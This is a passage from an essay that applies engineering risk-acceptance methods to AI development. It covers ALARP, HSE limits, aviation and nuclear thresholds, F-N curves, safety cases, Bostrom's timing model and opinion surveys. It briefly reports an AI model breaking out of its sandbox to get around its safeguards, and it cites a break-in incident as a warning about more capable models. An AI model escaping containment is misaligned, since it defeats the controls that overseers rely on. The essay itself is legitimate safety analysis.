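(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

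The result depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom as arguing mostly for speed, which Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The formula does rate a 3% chance of 1,400 years, with death otherwise, above a certain 40 years. Bostrom himself thinks few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models allow for such caution. He also counts only people alive today, so the harm he assigns to extinction leaves out the loss of all future generations. In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, and offers it as part of a fuller view. It is still an important part, because an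 opponent of AI who leaves today's deaths out of the comparison is also assuming a risk-free alternative.

### Comparisons with cars, aircraft and electricity

Defenders of a new technology often point to an older one that kills more people. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, calls this the sheer size fallacy. The fallacy is to reason that because people accept risk X, and risk Y is smaller, they should also accept Y. One of his examples, from the extracts published in Curry (2013), *Fallacies of risk*, is telling people to accept exposure to a chemical because lightning is more dangerous.

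Hansson argues that comparing two risks can directly guide a decision only if both belong to options in that decision. Comparing the risk from a chemical with the risk from lightning is therefore a mistake, because nobody is choosing between them. Someone deciding about a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of doing without one. Hansson adds that people seldom accept a risk by itself, but rather a package that includes the benefits.

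Cars kill more than a million people a year, far more than AI has killed so far, but accepting AI would add its risks to those of driving, not replace them. People accept cars for the journeys they make possible, and with brakes, licences and insurance. Comparing the risks of AI with those of cars becomes useful when an AI system would do the driving, because the alternative is then a human driver.

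Altman's comparison with aviation is better because he uses it to recommend a method, not to argue that AI must be acceptable because flying is. As with Factory A, the method works only if accidents are small enough to learn from. Regulators also have to approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, so anyone who takes the comparison seriously should want something similar for AI.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng has called AI "the new electricity", which is mainly a claim about how useful it will be. If he is right, that supports the premise about benefits. Early wiring killed people and burned down buildings until engineers developed better insulation, fuses and building codes, so the history of electricity also supports Wildavsky's view of learning. But AI differs from electricity in that it can act to get around its safeguards, as one of OpenAI's models did when it broke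 out of its sandbox.

Critics of AI can make the same mistake in reverse by arguing that nobody would board an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, so nobody should accept AI at those odds. This is close to what Hansson calls the converse sheer size fallacy. A traveller can take another flight or stay at home, whereas Bostrom's patient dies without the operation. The comparison is still a useful test of consistency, since anyone who would refuse the flight but accept AI should be able to say which benefits or alternatives make the difference.

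Several of Hansson's other fallacies involve mistaking a lack of knowledge for a lack of danger. In the proof-seeking fallacy, someone opposes any action against a suspected danger because science has not proved it exists. An AI company would commit this fallacy by resisting all limits on its models until someone proved that a model could escape human control. Scientists set a high standard of proof to avoid announcing effects that aren't real. In safety work, missing a real danger is often the worse error, so weaker evidence can justify action.

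The ostrich's fallacy is to assume that an undetectable harm is no harm. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. That is five more cases, but chance alone would often change the number of cases in a group that size by nine or ten. A chatbot that worsened the mental health of 0.5% of its users would probably pass a trial of 1,000 people, but it would harm five million if a billion people used it.

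Legislators commit the delay fallacy if they put off all rules on AI because they will understand it better next year. They could give the same reason next year, and the danger may grow in the meantime. Irving gives a similar warning that he expects the main disagreements about AI to last until it is too late to change course. People who pause development don't necessarily commit the fallacy, because they have made a decision about the danger, but they would if they kept extending the pause merely because there was more to learn.

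Other fallacies concern the role of experts. People commit the technocratic fallacy when they forget Lowrance's distinction between measuring a risk and judging whether it is acceptable. An AI laboratory's researchers may know best how a model behaves, but that doesn't entitle them to release it, nor does a scientist's fear of extinction entitle them to forbid its release. The consensus fallacy is to insist that experts agree on a single opinion. A committee with Irving and the Anthropic researcher on it could probably agree on the phrase "a serious risk", but politicians would learn more from hearing that one said 50% and the other more than 10%. An executive who assumes that people worried about AI must have misunderstood it commits the infallibility fallacy, because experts can be wrong too.

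Hansson describes a "fallacy of pricing", the assumption that weighing a risk requires putting a general price on it. He doesn't know whether he would prefer $8,000 or a better mark in mathematics for his child, and he thinks that putting prices on lives hides moral dilemmas. Bostrom's simplest model uses years of life instead of money, but it runs into the same difficulty when it trades one person's death for another's extra centuries of life. Bostrom's opponents, on the other hand, can be tempted by the fallacy of naturalness. Someone who ignores deaths from old age because ageing is natural leaves out most of what Bostrom hopes AI could prevent.

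### Pausing is not risk-free either

If nothing is risk-free, pausing AI development carries risk too, so the claim is no reason to prefer either pausing or continuing. It is more useful to compare the downsides of a pause with how much danger it would remove.

Bostrom's simplest assumptions allow a rough calculation. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a one-year pause. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and an 80% chance of giving that person 1,400 expected years of life, for an overall expectation of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. Waiting a year does equally well if safety research in that year cuts the risk to about 18%. If the risk today is 50%, as Irving believes, cutting it to about 49% is enough. Even on assumptions that weigh against delay, modest progress on safety can be enough to justify a pause.

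When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment while researchers study the actual system. This plan depends on people being able to contain the system during the pause.

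*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the danger during a pause directly. A laboratory that stops to do research still has its existing systems, which may cause harm while it learns. A pause is worthwhile if it takes more from the danger ahead than it adds in the meantime. If research lowers the continuing danger at a rate m per month, a pause of δ months adds as much exposure as this many months at the starting rate:

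(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

If m is 0.1, or about 10% a month, a one-year pause adds about seven months' worth of exposure. If the research achieves nothing, the pause adds the full twelve months and does not reduce the danger ahead. The calculation assumes that the laboratory resumes development at its old pace, but development may resume faster if computing power keeps growing during the pause.

Governments could also carry out a pause badly. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. For example, a pause might come too early and make people unwilling to try another, or an exemption for national security might move the work into military laboratories. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may leap forward when it ends. A temporary pause may also become a permanent ban. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects something like this, because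 AI progress relies on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. If so, a sudden leap after the pause would be less likely.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks there is little chance that a pause would last for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is "minuscule" next to the harm from regulating it too little. Much of her case is that a later government can end a mistaken pause, but nobody can undo an extinction. Her comparison is weaker for people who are already old or ill, because ending a pause after they die would not help them.

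## How do engineers decide that a risk is low enough?

The case for going ahead with AI needs the premise that the risk is below some stated level. Chemical plants, airliners and nuclear reactors have had such levels for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that most standards share. An organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, then lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, compares the estimates with its criteria, and reduces any risk that doesn't meet them. The criteria come first because managers who have already seen the estimate can pick a limit that their product meets.

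### Remove, reduce, guard, then judge

Before judging whether a risk is low enough, engineers ask whether the hazard needs to exist, as Kletz did with storage tanks. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, ranks eliminating the hazard first, for instance by switching to a hydraulic fluid that doesn't burn. Reducing the hazard comes next, such as by keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site. Guarding against it comes last, and here engineers prefer physical equipment to written procedures, and measures that protect everybody to measures that protect one person. A fan that clears fumes from a workshop is better than masks because it also protects workers who forget to put a mask on.

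Engineers can make most of these decisions without calculating the risk. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, judges risks. HSE expects companies at least to match established good practice, whatever their own estimates of the risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard stays on even when someone uses the machine for only a minute. In HSE's experience, following good practice controls most risks well enough. Numerical estimates matter more when a hazard is new and has no established good practice.

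### What "reasonably practicable" means

Some risk usually remains after all this. British law requires employers to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable". The meaning of the phrase comes largely from a case about a coal miner named Edwards, who died when the supports of an underground roadway gave way. The law blog post *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010) recounts that the Board, which ran the mines, said it could not afford to shore up every roadway. But it only had to shore up those that needed it.

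In its 1949 judgment, the Court of Appeal said that an owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave a measure out only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", a phrase that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes from the judgment. A measure is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the benefit. According to ONR, inspectors ignore whether a company can afford a measure and hold small firms to the same standard as large ones.

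### Three regions of risk

The court gave no upper limit on risk. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from such stations was tolerable. He wanted the public's opinion to underlie them, as HSE recalled when it published the guidelines. HSE later extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. At the launch in 2001, the chair of the commission that oversaw HSE said that risks "cannot, and should not, be eliminated", according to EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks*. This is a regulator's way of saying that nothing is risk-free, but HSE published limits along with it. They are annual chances of death for one person:

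- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for society's benefit. HSE would rule the activity out whatever its benefits, unless there were exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable:** between those limits and 1 in a million. People put up with the risk for the sake of the benefits, but only while the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.
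- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million, for workers and public alike. Inspectors don't usually ask for more, though the company must still take any reasonably practicable measure.

The scheme combines three ideas that work badly alone. A fixed limit protects each person equally, including the neighbours of Hansson's polluting factory, but gives a company no reason to improve once it has met the limit. Weighing costs against benefits gives companies a reason to keep improving, but could justify exposing a few people to enormous danger if enough others gained. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost. In HSE's example, a furniture maker would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicine factory.

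The upper limits are lenient. A worker who faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. HSE says that these limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better. In 1999–2000 the death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work. Most of the pressure to improve therefore comes from ALARP and good practice.

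Employers could also get around a limit on individual risk by dividing a dangerous job among more people. If a job carries a 1-in-500 chance of death each year, twice the limit, four people could do it for three months each. Each would then face a 1-in-2,000 risk, but the expected number of deaths would stay the same. HSE prevents this by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person who does the job for a standard period, regardless of who actually does it.

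Even a risk below 1 in a million a year can justify action. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain. HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants, many of them young, faced a much higher risk than average.

HSE is stricter about new homes near chemical plants. It generally advises against building them where the risk of death exceeds 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. Refusing permission for new homes costs relatively little, whereas making an existing site safer can cost a great deal.

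### A barrier for £3 million

Suppose a chemical company could build a barrier for £3 million. Its engineers expect it to prevent half a death over its lifetime, so two such barriers would prevent one death on average. The company values preventing a death at £2 million.

benefit = 0.5 × £2 million = £1 million

cost ÷ benefit = £3 million ÷ £1 million = 3

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the barrier. Under ALARP, the company has to build it unless a ratio of 3 is grossly disproportionate. The courts have never set a figure, and HSE has no formula, but its guidance reports rules of thumb that go back to the Sizewell B inquiry. Costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public. The same barrier then gets three different answers:

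- If it protects members of the public from a low risk, the company can leave it out.
- If it protects workers, the case is borderline.
- If it protects members of the public from a high risk, the company must build it, and would have to even at £9 million.

The result depends as much on the engineers' estimate as on the rule. The ratio rises to 6 if the barrier would prevent only a quarter of a death, and falls to 1.5 if it would prevent a whole one. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions this way, especially when arguing against a safety measure.

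Not everyone agrees that the law should favour safety this heavily. The safety magazine SHP points out that the Edwards case was a personal injury claim, not a prosecution, and came before the 1974 Act that now governs health and safety. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that in 2011 a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law's wording. Nail's law firm had lobbied for a change, and in November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed replacing the test with a requirement to do what is "proportionate" given the level of risk. If "proportionate" came to mean that costs should roughly match benefits, the company could leave out the barrier in all three cases.

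In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government took a milder approach. It promised to define gross disproportion in law for the nuclear industry by the end of 2026 and to keep the existing level of protection. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the promised work on defining risk was over 90 days overdue by late September.

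### Uncertain figures and the price of a life

Critics of cost-benefit analysis object that its figures are often guesses. A company that doesn't want to pay for a safety barrier can usually find a defensible estimate showing that the barrier isn't worth building. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) responds that the analysis should never be the only argument and cannot justify doing less than good practice requires. Where the likelihood of an accident is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that it will happen and considers only the consequences. These rules are sensible, but analysts who check a result by varying its assumptions can still miss errors in the assumptions they didn't think to vary.

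The decision can also depend on technical choices, such as how much to discount future benefits. Economists usually give less weight to a benefit the longer people must wait for it, and the British Treasury's standard discount rate is 3.5% a year. At that rate, a death prevented 30 years from now would count for about 36% of a death prevented today. HSE uses a rate of 1.5% for safety benefits because it reasons that people value safety more as they grow richer. At this lower rate, the same death prevented would count for about 64%.

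Other critics object to putting any price on a life, which Hansson calls a fallacy. HSE replies that its figure, £1 million in 2001, means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that anybody's life is worth £1 million. If 100,000 people each paid £10, they would spend £1 million and could expect to prevent one death, without knowing whose.

This reply is convincing for small risks spread over many people, but it fails for large ones. Hardly anyone who would pay £10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death would accept £500,000 for a 50% chance of dying. That is a good reason to also have an upper limit on individual risk.

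A company that turns down the barrier has decided that preventing half a death is not worth £3 million, even if it never put a price on a life. Defenders of pricing add that a road authority might prevent a death for every £2 million it spends, so the £3 million would save more lives there. This argument is strong when one public body controls both budgets, but much weaker when a private company would keep the money.

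### One failure in a billion flight hours

In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, according to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. Regulators arrived at it by working backwards from experience. Airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. To do no worse, a new design could have one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators then supposed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

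1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption, so the famous billion is partly a matter of bookkeeping.

Engineers divide each share again among the parts of a system. Suppose pilots lose control of an aircraft only if all three of its hydraulic systems fail. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000). Each supplier can then test its system against the 1,000-hour target in months, which would be impossible with a target of a billion hours.

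Hydraulic systems can fail together, though, just as separately written versions of a program can. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner burst over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. More than 110 people died in the crash landing. Designers therefore have to look for single events, such as a fire or a careless repair, that could disable several safeguards together. Regulators also don't allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

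Less severe failures have looser limits, about one in ten million hours for "hazardous" failures and one in 100,000 for "major" ones. How engineers classify a failure therefore determines how rare it must be. Boeing rated the unwanted activation of a flight-control program on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would correct the problem within seconds. The program relied on a single sensor, and its unwanted activation contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

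Aviation regulators require more thorough design, review and testing of the software whose failure would do the most harm. They don't ask for a software failure rate, because nobody can test for one as low as the billion-to-one target for an airliner. Deciding that an airliner meets that target therefore depends partly on calculation and partly on a judgement that its programmers worked carefully enough.

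### Nuclear limits

British nuclear regulators use the same limits for the public as HSE, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares nuclear risk with the other risks people face. Under goals it adopted in 1986, a power station should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. These goals are hard to apply directly to pumps and valves, so engineers also work to a target of no more than one severely damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation.

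The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, over which that target would allow about two such accidents. At least five reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Many older reactors were not designed to meet the American target, so the higher count doesn't show that modern estimates are wrong. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, much as one burst engine cut off all the hydraulics on the DC-10.

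Regulators also limit radiation doses, which they measure in millisieverts. The standard assumption is that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. On that assumption, a dose of 0.02 millisieverts carries about a 1-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. British regulators long used 0.02 millisieverts a year as the level below which they would not normally seek improvements for people living near a nuclear site.

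The British government considers this level far too cautious, since the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. In July 2026 ONR (2026) proposed raising it to 0.1 millisieverts, at which inspectors "should not seek additional safety improvements". By the same arithmetic, the risk at that level would rise to about 5 in a million a year, well below the 1 in 10,000 that HSE regards as unacceptable. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (nuclear-news, 2026) that the wider programme of reform rests on assumption rather than evidence and plays down safety risks.

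The United States may go further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed abolishing ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), the American version of ALARP for radiation, while keeping the dose limits (McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*). Companies would instead have to take set actions under a "graded approach". Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, thinks ALARA was a fair idea but in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures, because people disagree about what is "reasonable" (Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

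Her complaint has some merit, since a duty to keep improving has no obvious end. But the American limit for workers is high, at 50 millisieverts a year. If risk is proportional to dose, a worker who received that much would face a risk of roughly 2 in 1,000 for each year of work, about twice HSE's upper limit. Few workers receive close to that dose, partly because of ALARA.

### Why one large accident may count for more than many small ones

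Engineers use a graph called an F-N curve to judge the risk of many people dying in one accident, which limits on individual risk don't measure. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the expected number of accidents per year at the site that kill N or more people. Regulators draw a limit line on the same graph, and a site fails if any part of its curve is above that line.

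As the single starting point for its limit, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the risk that remained at a group of oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, after the companies had made improvements. Ministers judged that risk to be just tolerable after Parliament had discussed the danger. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

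To judge accidents of other sizes, somebody has to decide how steeply the line falls. The simplest choice is to keep F × N constant, so that an accident ten times as large has to be ten times as rare:

F × N = 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01

On this line, an accident that kills 500 people may happen at most once in 50,000 years. Other regulators want large accidents to be rarer than that. The Dutch guideline keeps F × N² constant, so an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare. A line that steep through HSE's point would allow an accident that kills 500 people only once in 500,000 years.

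Two factories show how the lines differ. Each year, Factory A has a 1-in-10 chance of killing ten people, and Factory B has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million. Both exceed the first line's limit by a factor of 100. Factory A exceeds the steeper line's limit by a factor of 20, and Factory B exceeds it by a factor of two million.

Supporters of the steeper line argue that a very large accident does harm beyond the deaths it causes. It can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a whole community and leave too few people to repair the damage. Estimates for very rare accidents are also the least reliable, so a stricter limit leaves room for error. Opponents argue that a hundred people who die in separate accidents matter as much as a hundred who die together. If a company spends its safety budget on preventing one large accident, more people may die in small ones.

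Any such line can also fail a site with fewer expected deaths than one that passes, as Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed in 1997. If the line is set at F × N = 0.01, a site fails if its only possible accident would kill 100 people and happens on average once in 9,000 years. Its expected deaths are about 0.011 a year. A site that could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths passes if it stays just below the line throughout, although its expected deaths are about 0.075 a year, nearly seven times as many. An F-N curve is therefore best used as a warning about large accidents, alongside the expected number of deaths.

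### At least as good as the old system

French railway engineers avoid most of these calculations with a rule called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use. A driverless metro line, for example, may introduce new kinds of accident if it prevents at least as much harm of other kinds.

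GAMAB is easy to explain, and nobody has to price a life or agree on a tolerable number of deaths. Passengers also have an assurance that the change won't make them less safe. But the rule works only if a comparable system exists. If that system was dangerous, its replacement can be nearly as dangerous. GAMAB also doesn't require a company to make a cheap improvement once it has matched the old system, whereas ALARP would.

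The comparison is fairest when the new system replaces the old one. If the new system runs alongside the old one, or attracts many more passengers, total deaths can rise even though each journey is as safe as before.

### Safety cases

After a regulator sets a limit, someone has to show that a particular plant or aircraft meets it. In many industries the operator does this by writing a safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies the safety of an installation at each stage of its life. An operator might claim that a fuel tank will not overflow, argue that either of two separate alarms would give enough warning, and offer test records for both as evidence. A reader can challenge any part of the argument, for example by asking whether the two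 alarms share a power supply.

Safety cases suit complicated and unusual machines, because no inspector could write a complete set of rules for them in advance. They also make operators responsible for understanding their machines. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. AI developers have since begun to write safety cases too.

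A safety case can also look thorough and be badly wrong. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked and ignited on a very hot air duct. The design faults behind the fire were decades old. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case meant to find this kind of danger.

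The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. Haddon-Cave also criticised the ministry's team and QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, for failing to check the work properly.

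He found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. As with Factory B, a long run without a disaster was weak evidence that one could not happen.

Nimrod alone doesn't show that safety cases generally fail, but any safety case creates the same temptation, because people asked to argue that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming them "risk cases" and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written mainly by the people who operate the equipment. An independent reviewer can also help, if they try to show that the system is dangerous rather than just check that the document is complete.

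The same complaint has returned in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) said that safety cases should be documents for operators to use, not "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". ONR's draft principles also warn that writing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe. People still have to carry out the inspections, maintenance and training that the safety case relies on.

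## Which risks do people accept, and who may accept them for others?

Sir Frank Layfield called for published limits on nuclear risk and wanted them to be based on public opinion. Researchers can find out what risks the public will accept in two main ways, by studying the risks people have put up with in the past or by asking them.

### Inferring acceptance from accident records

In a 1969 paper in *Science*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried the first method. He assumed that a society gradually settles on a tolerable balance between a technology's dangers and its benefits, so accident statistics should show what balance people prefer. For each activity, he estimated the chance of death per hour and the yearly benefit per person in dollars, then plotted one against the other. He drew one curve for voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, and another for involuntary risks,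 such as those of electric power.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote Starr's main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

Otway and Cohen then fitted new curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, not 3. For involuntary ones, the power was about 6. Doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve had only four points: cars, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned natural hazards no benefit, so he had to place them arbitrarily. Airlines were counted as involuntary,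 though many people would call a holiday flight voluntary.

A single assumption could also change the results greatly. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. Under Starr's cubic rule, a tenfold difference in benefit makes a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk. For electricity, the choice of method could therefore account for the whole gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

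Otway and Cohen still thought people accept more risk when they have some control over it or can avoid it, but they considered any exact ratio speculative. HSE's upper limit on risk for workers is ten times its limit for the public, not a thousand times.

Even a better curve would show only what people had put up with. Accident records measure how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people thought it was. Millions of people took up smoking before doctors had shown that it causes lung cancer, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they accepted that risk. People also have to choose from what is on offer. If a man works in a mine because his town has no other employer, his taking the job doesn't make the mine safe enough.

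### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned 76 people about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Some judged the benefits of each item and others judged the risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item judged twice as risky as the lowest got 20. Everyone then said whether each item's current risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be, and by how much it should change.

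Participants read that almost any activity carries some risk, but that "Ideally, the risks should be zero". The researchers called a risk acceptable if the drawbacks of making the activity safer would outweigh the benefits. In half of their judgements, participants said the activity should be safer, while in 40% they found the risk acceptable and in 10% they thought it could be higher. This is evidence against Starr's method, because if people's past behaviour revealed what they found acceptable, participants should have been content with most of these risks. They did allow somewhat more risk for activities they considered more beneficial, as Starr had supposed.

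The sample was small, and the researchers described the League as generally liberal and environmentally minded. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans from a wider range of backgrounds. These participants wanted more safety in only 26% of judgements and found the risk acceptable in 66%. Some of the activities had become safer since 1978, so it is hard to say whether attitudes had relaxed.

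The link between benefit and acceptable risk had also disappeared. Participants rated handguns the most dangerous of the 30 items but on average considered the risk from them about right. They wanted cars, which they rated less dangerous, to be roughly five to eight times safer. Lowrance thought people confuse how large a risk is with whether it is acceptable, but these participants judged the two very differently.

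### Dread and unfamiliarity

Participants in both studies also rated every item on nine scales, including how voluntary the risk was, how new it was, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise them as two factors. Slovic made these widely known in a 1987 article, "Perception of Risk":

- **Dread:** people feel that they cannot control the hazard, that it could kill many at once, and that those in danger are not those who benefit.
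- **Unfamiliarity:** the hazard is new, its effects are delayed or hard to see, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well.

Nuclear power scored high on both factors in Slovic's work, and bicycles scored low on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, and dread predicted this better than the other factor did. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread had an even greater influence on perceived risk in 2013.

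Slovic also explained why an accident that kills nobody can cause great alarm. An accident with an unfamiliar technology may be a warning of worse to come, whereas people learn little about trains from a train crash. The break-in at Hugging Face was an accident of the first kind, because it matters mostly as a warning about more capable models.

Researchers disagree about whether governments should give weight to these feelings. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, treat many of them as errors. They argue that society worries too much about vivid but unlikely dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and about new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while doing too little about the risks from cars and diet. More people will die if a government spends its money on the most frightening hazards instead of the deadliest.

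In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) regard the public's opinions about risk as largely consistent and reasonable. The best evidence for this is their 1979 study, in which lay people expected nuclear power to cause fewer deaths in an average year than any other item on the list but still ranked its risk the highest. Many feared a rare disaster and counted that as part of the risk.

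Some of the reasons people dread a hazard are also good reasons for caution. Regulators who use the steeper F-N line share the public's aversion to large accidents. Estimates for new technologies are less reliable, so some extra caution about them is sensible. But people may also dread a hazard because they saw it in a film. Familiarity can make them fear a hazard too little, as it may have done with handguns, and people who use a chatbot every day may come to fear AI less even if it has become no safer.

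### What people say about the risks of AI

Most surveys about AI measure opinions of its pace, not how much risk people would accept. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll from January 2026 in which 59% of American voters said AI was moving too quickly, 33% said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also reports that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), by Safe AI Campaign, which campaigns for regulation, puts the share in Australia at almost two-thirds.

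Opinion is more evenly divided on whether AI is worth its risks. In May 2026, Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) asked 1,000 people whether they agreed that "on balance, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks." About 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March. Of these, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, 42% expected a negative one, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. These results are compatible, since people can think a technology is worth having and still want it to arrive more slowly.

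Questions about policy are harder to interpret. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would exceed the best human performance in virtually all mental tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. After that, 64% said either that nobody should ever develop such AI or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. The 30% who chose "never" came closest to demanding zero risk.

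In the same survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe, so more than a third must have supported both. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, although heavily regulated development was still the most popular option. Many respondents probably agreed with whatever sounded sensible at the time. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That result also needs caution, because an off switch sounds like a precaution with no drawbacks.

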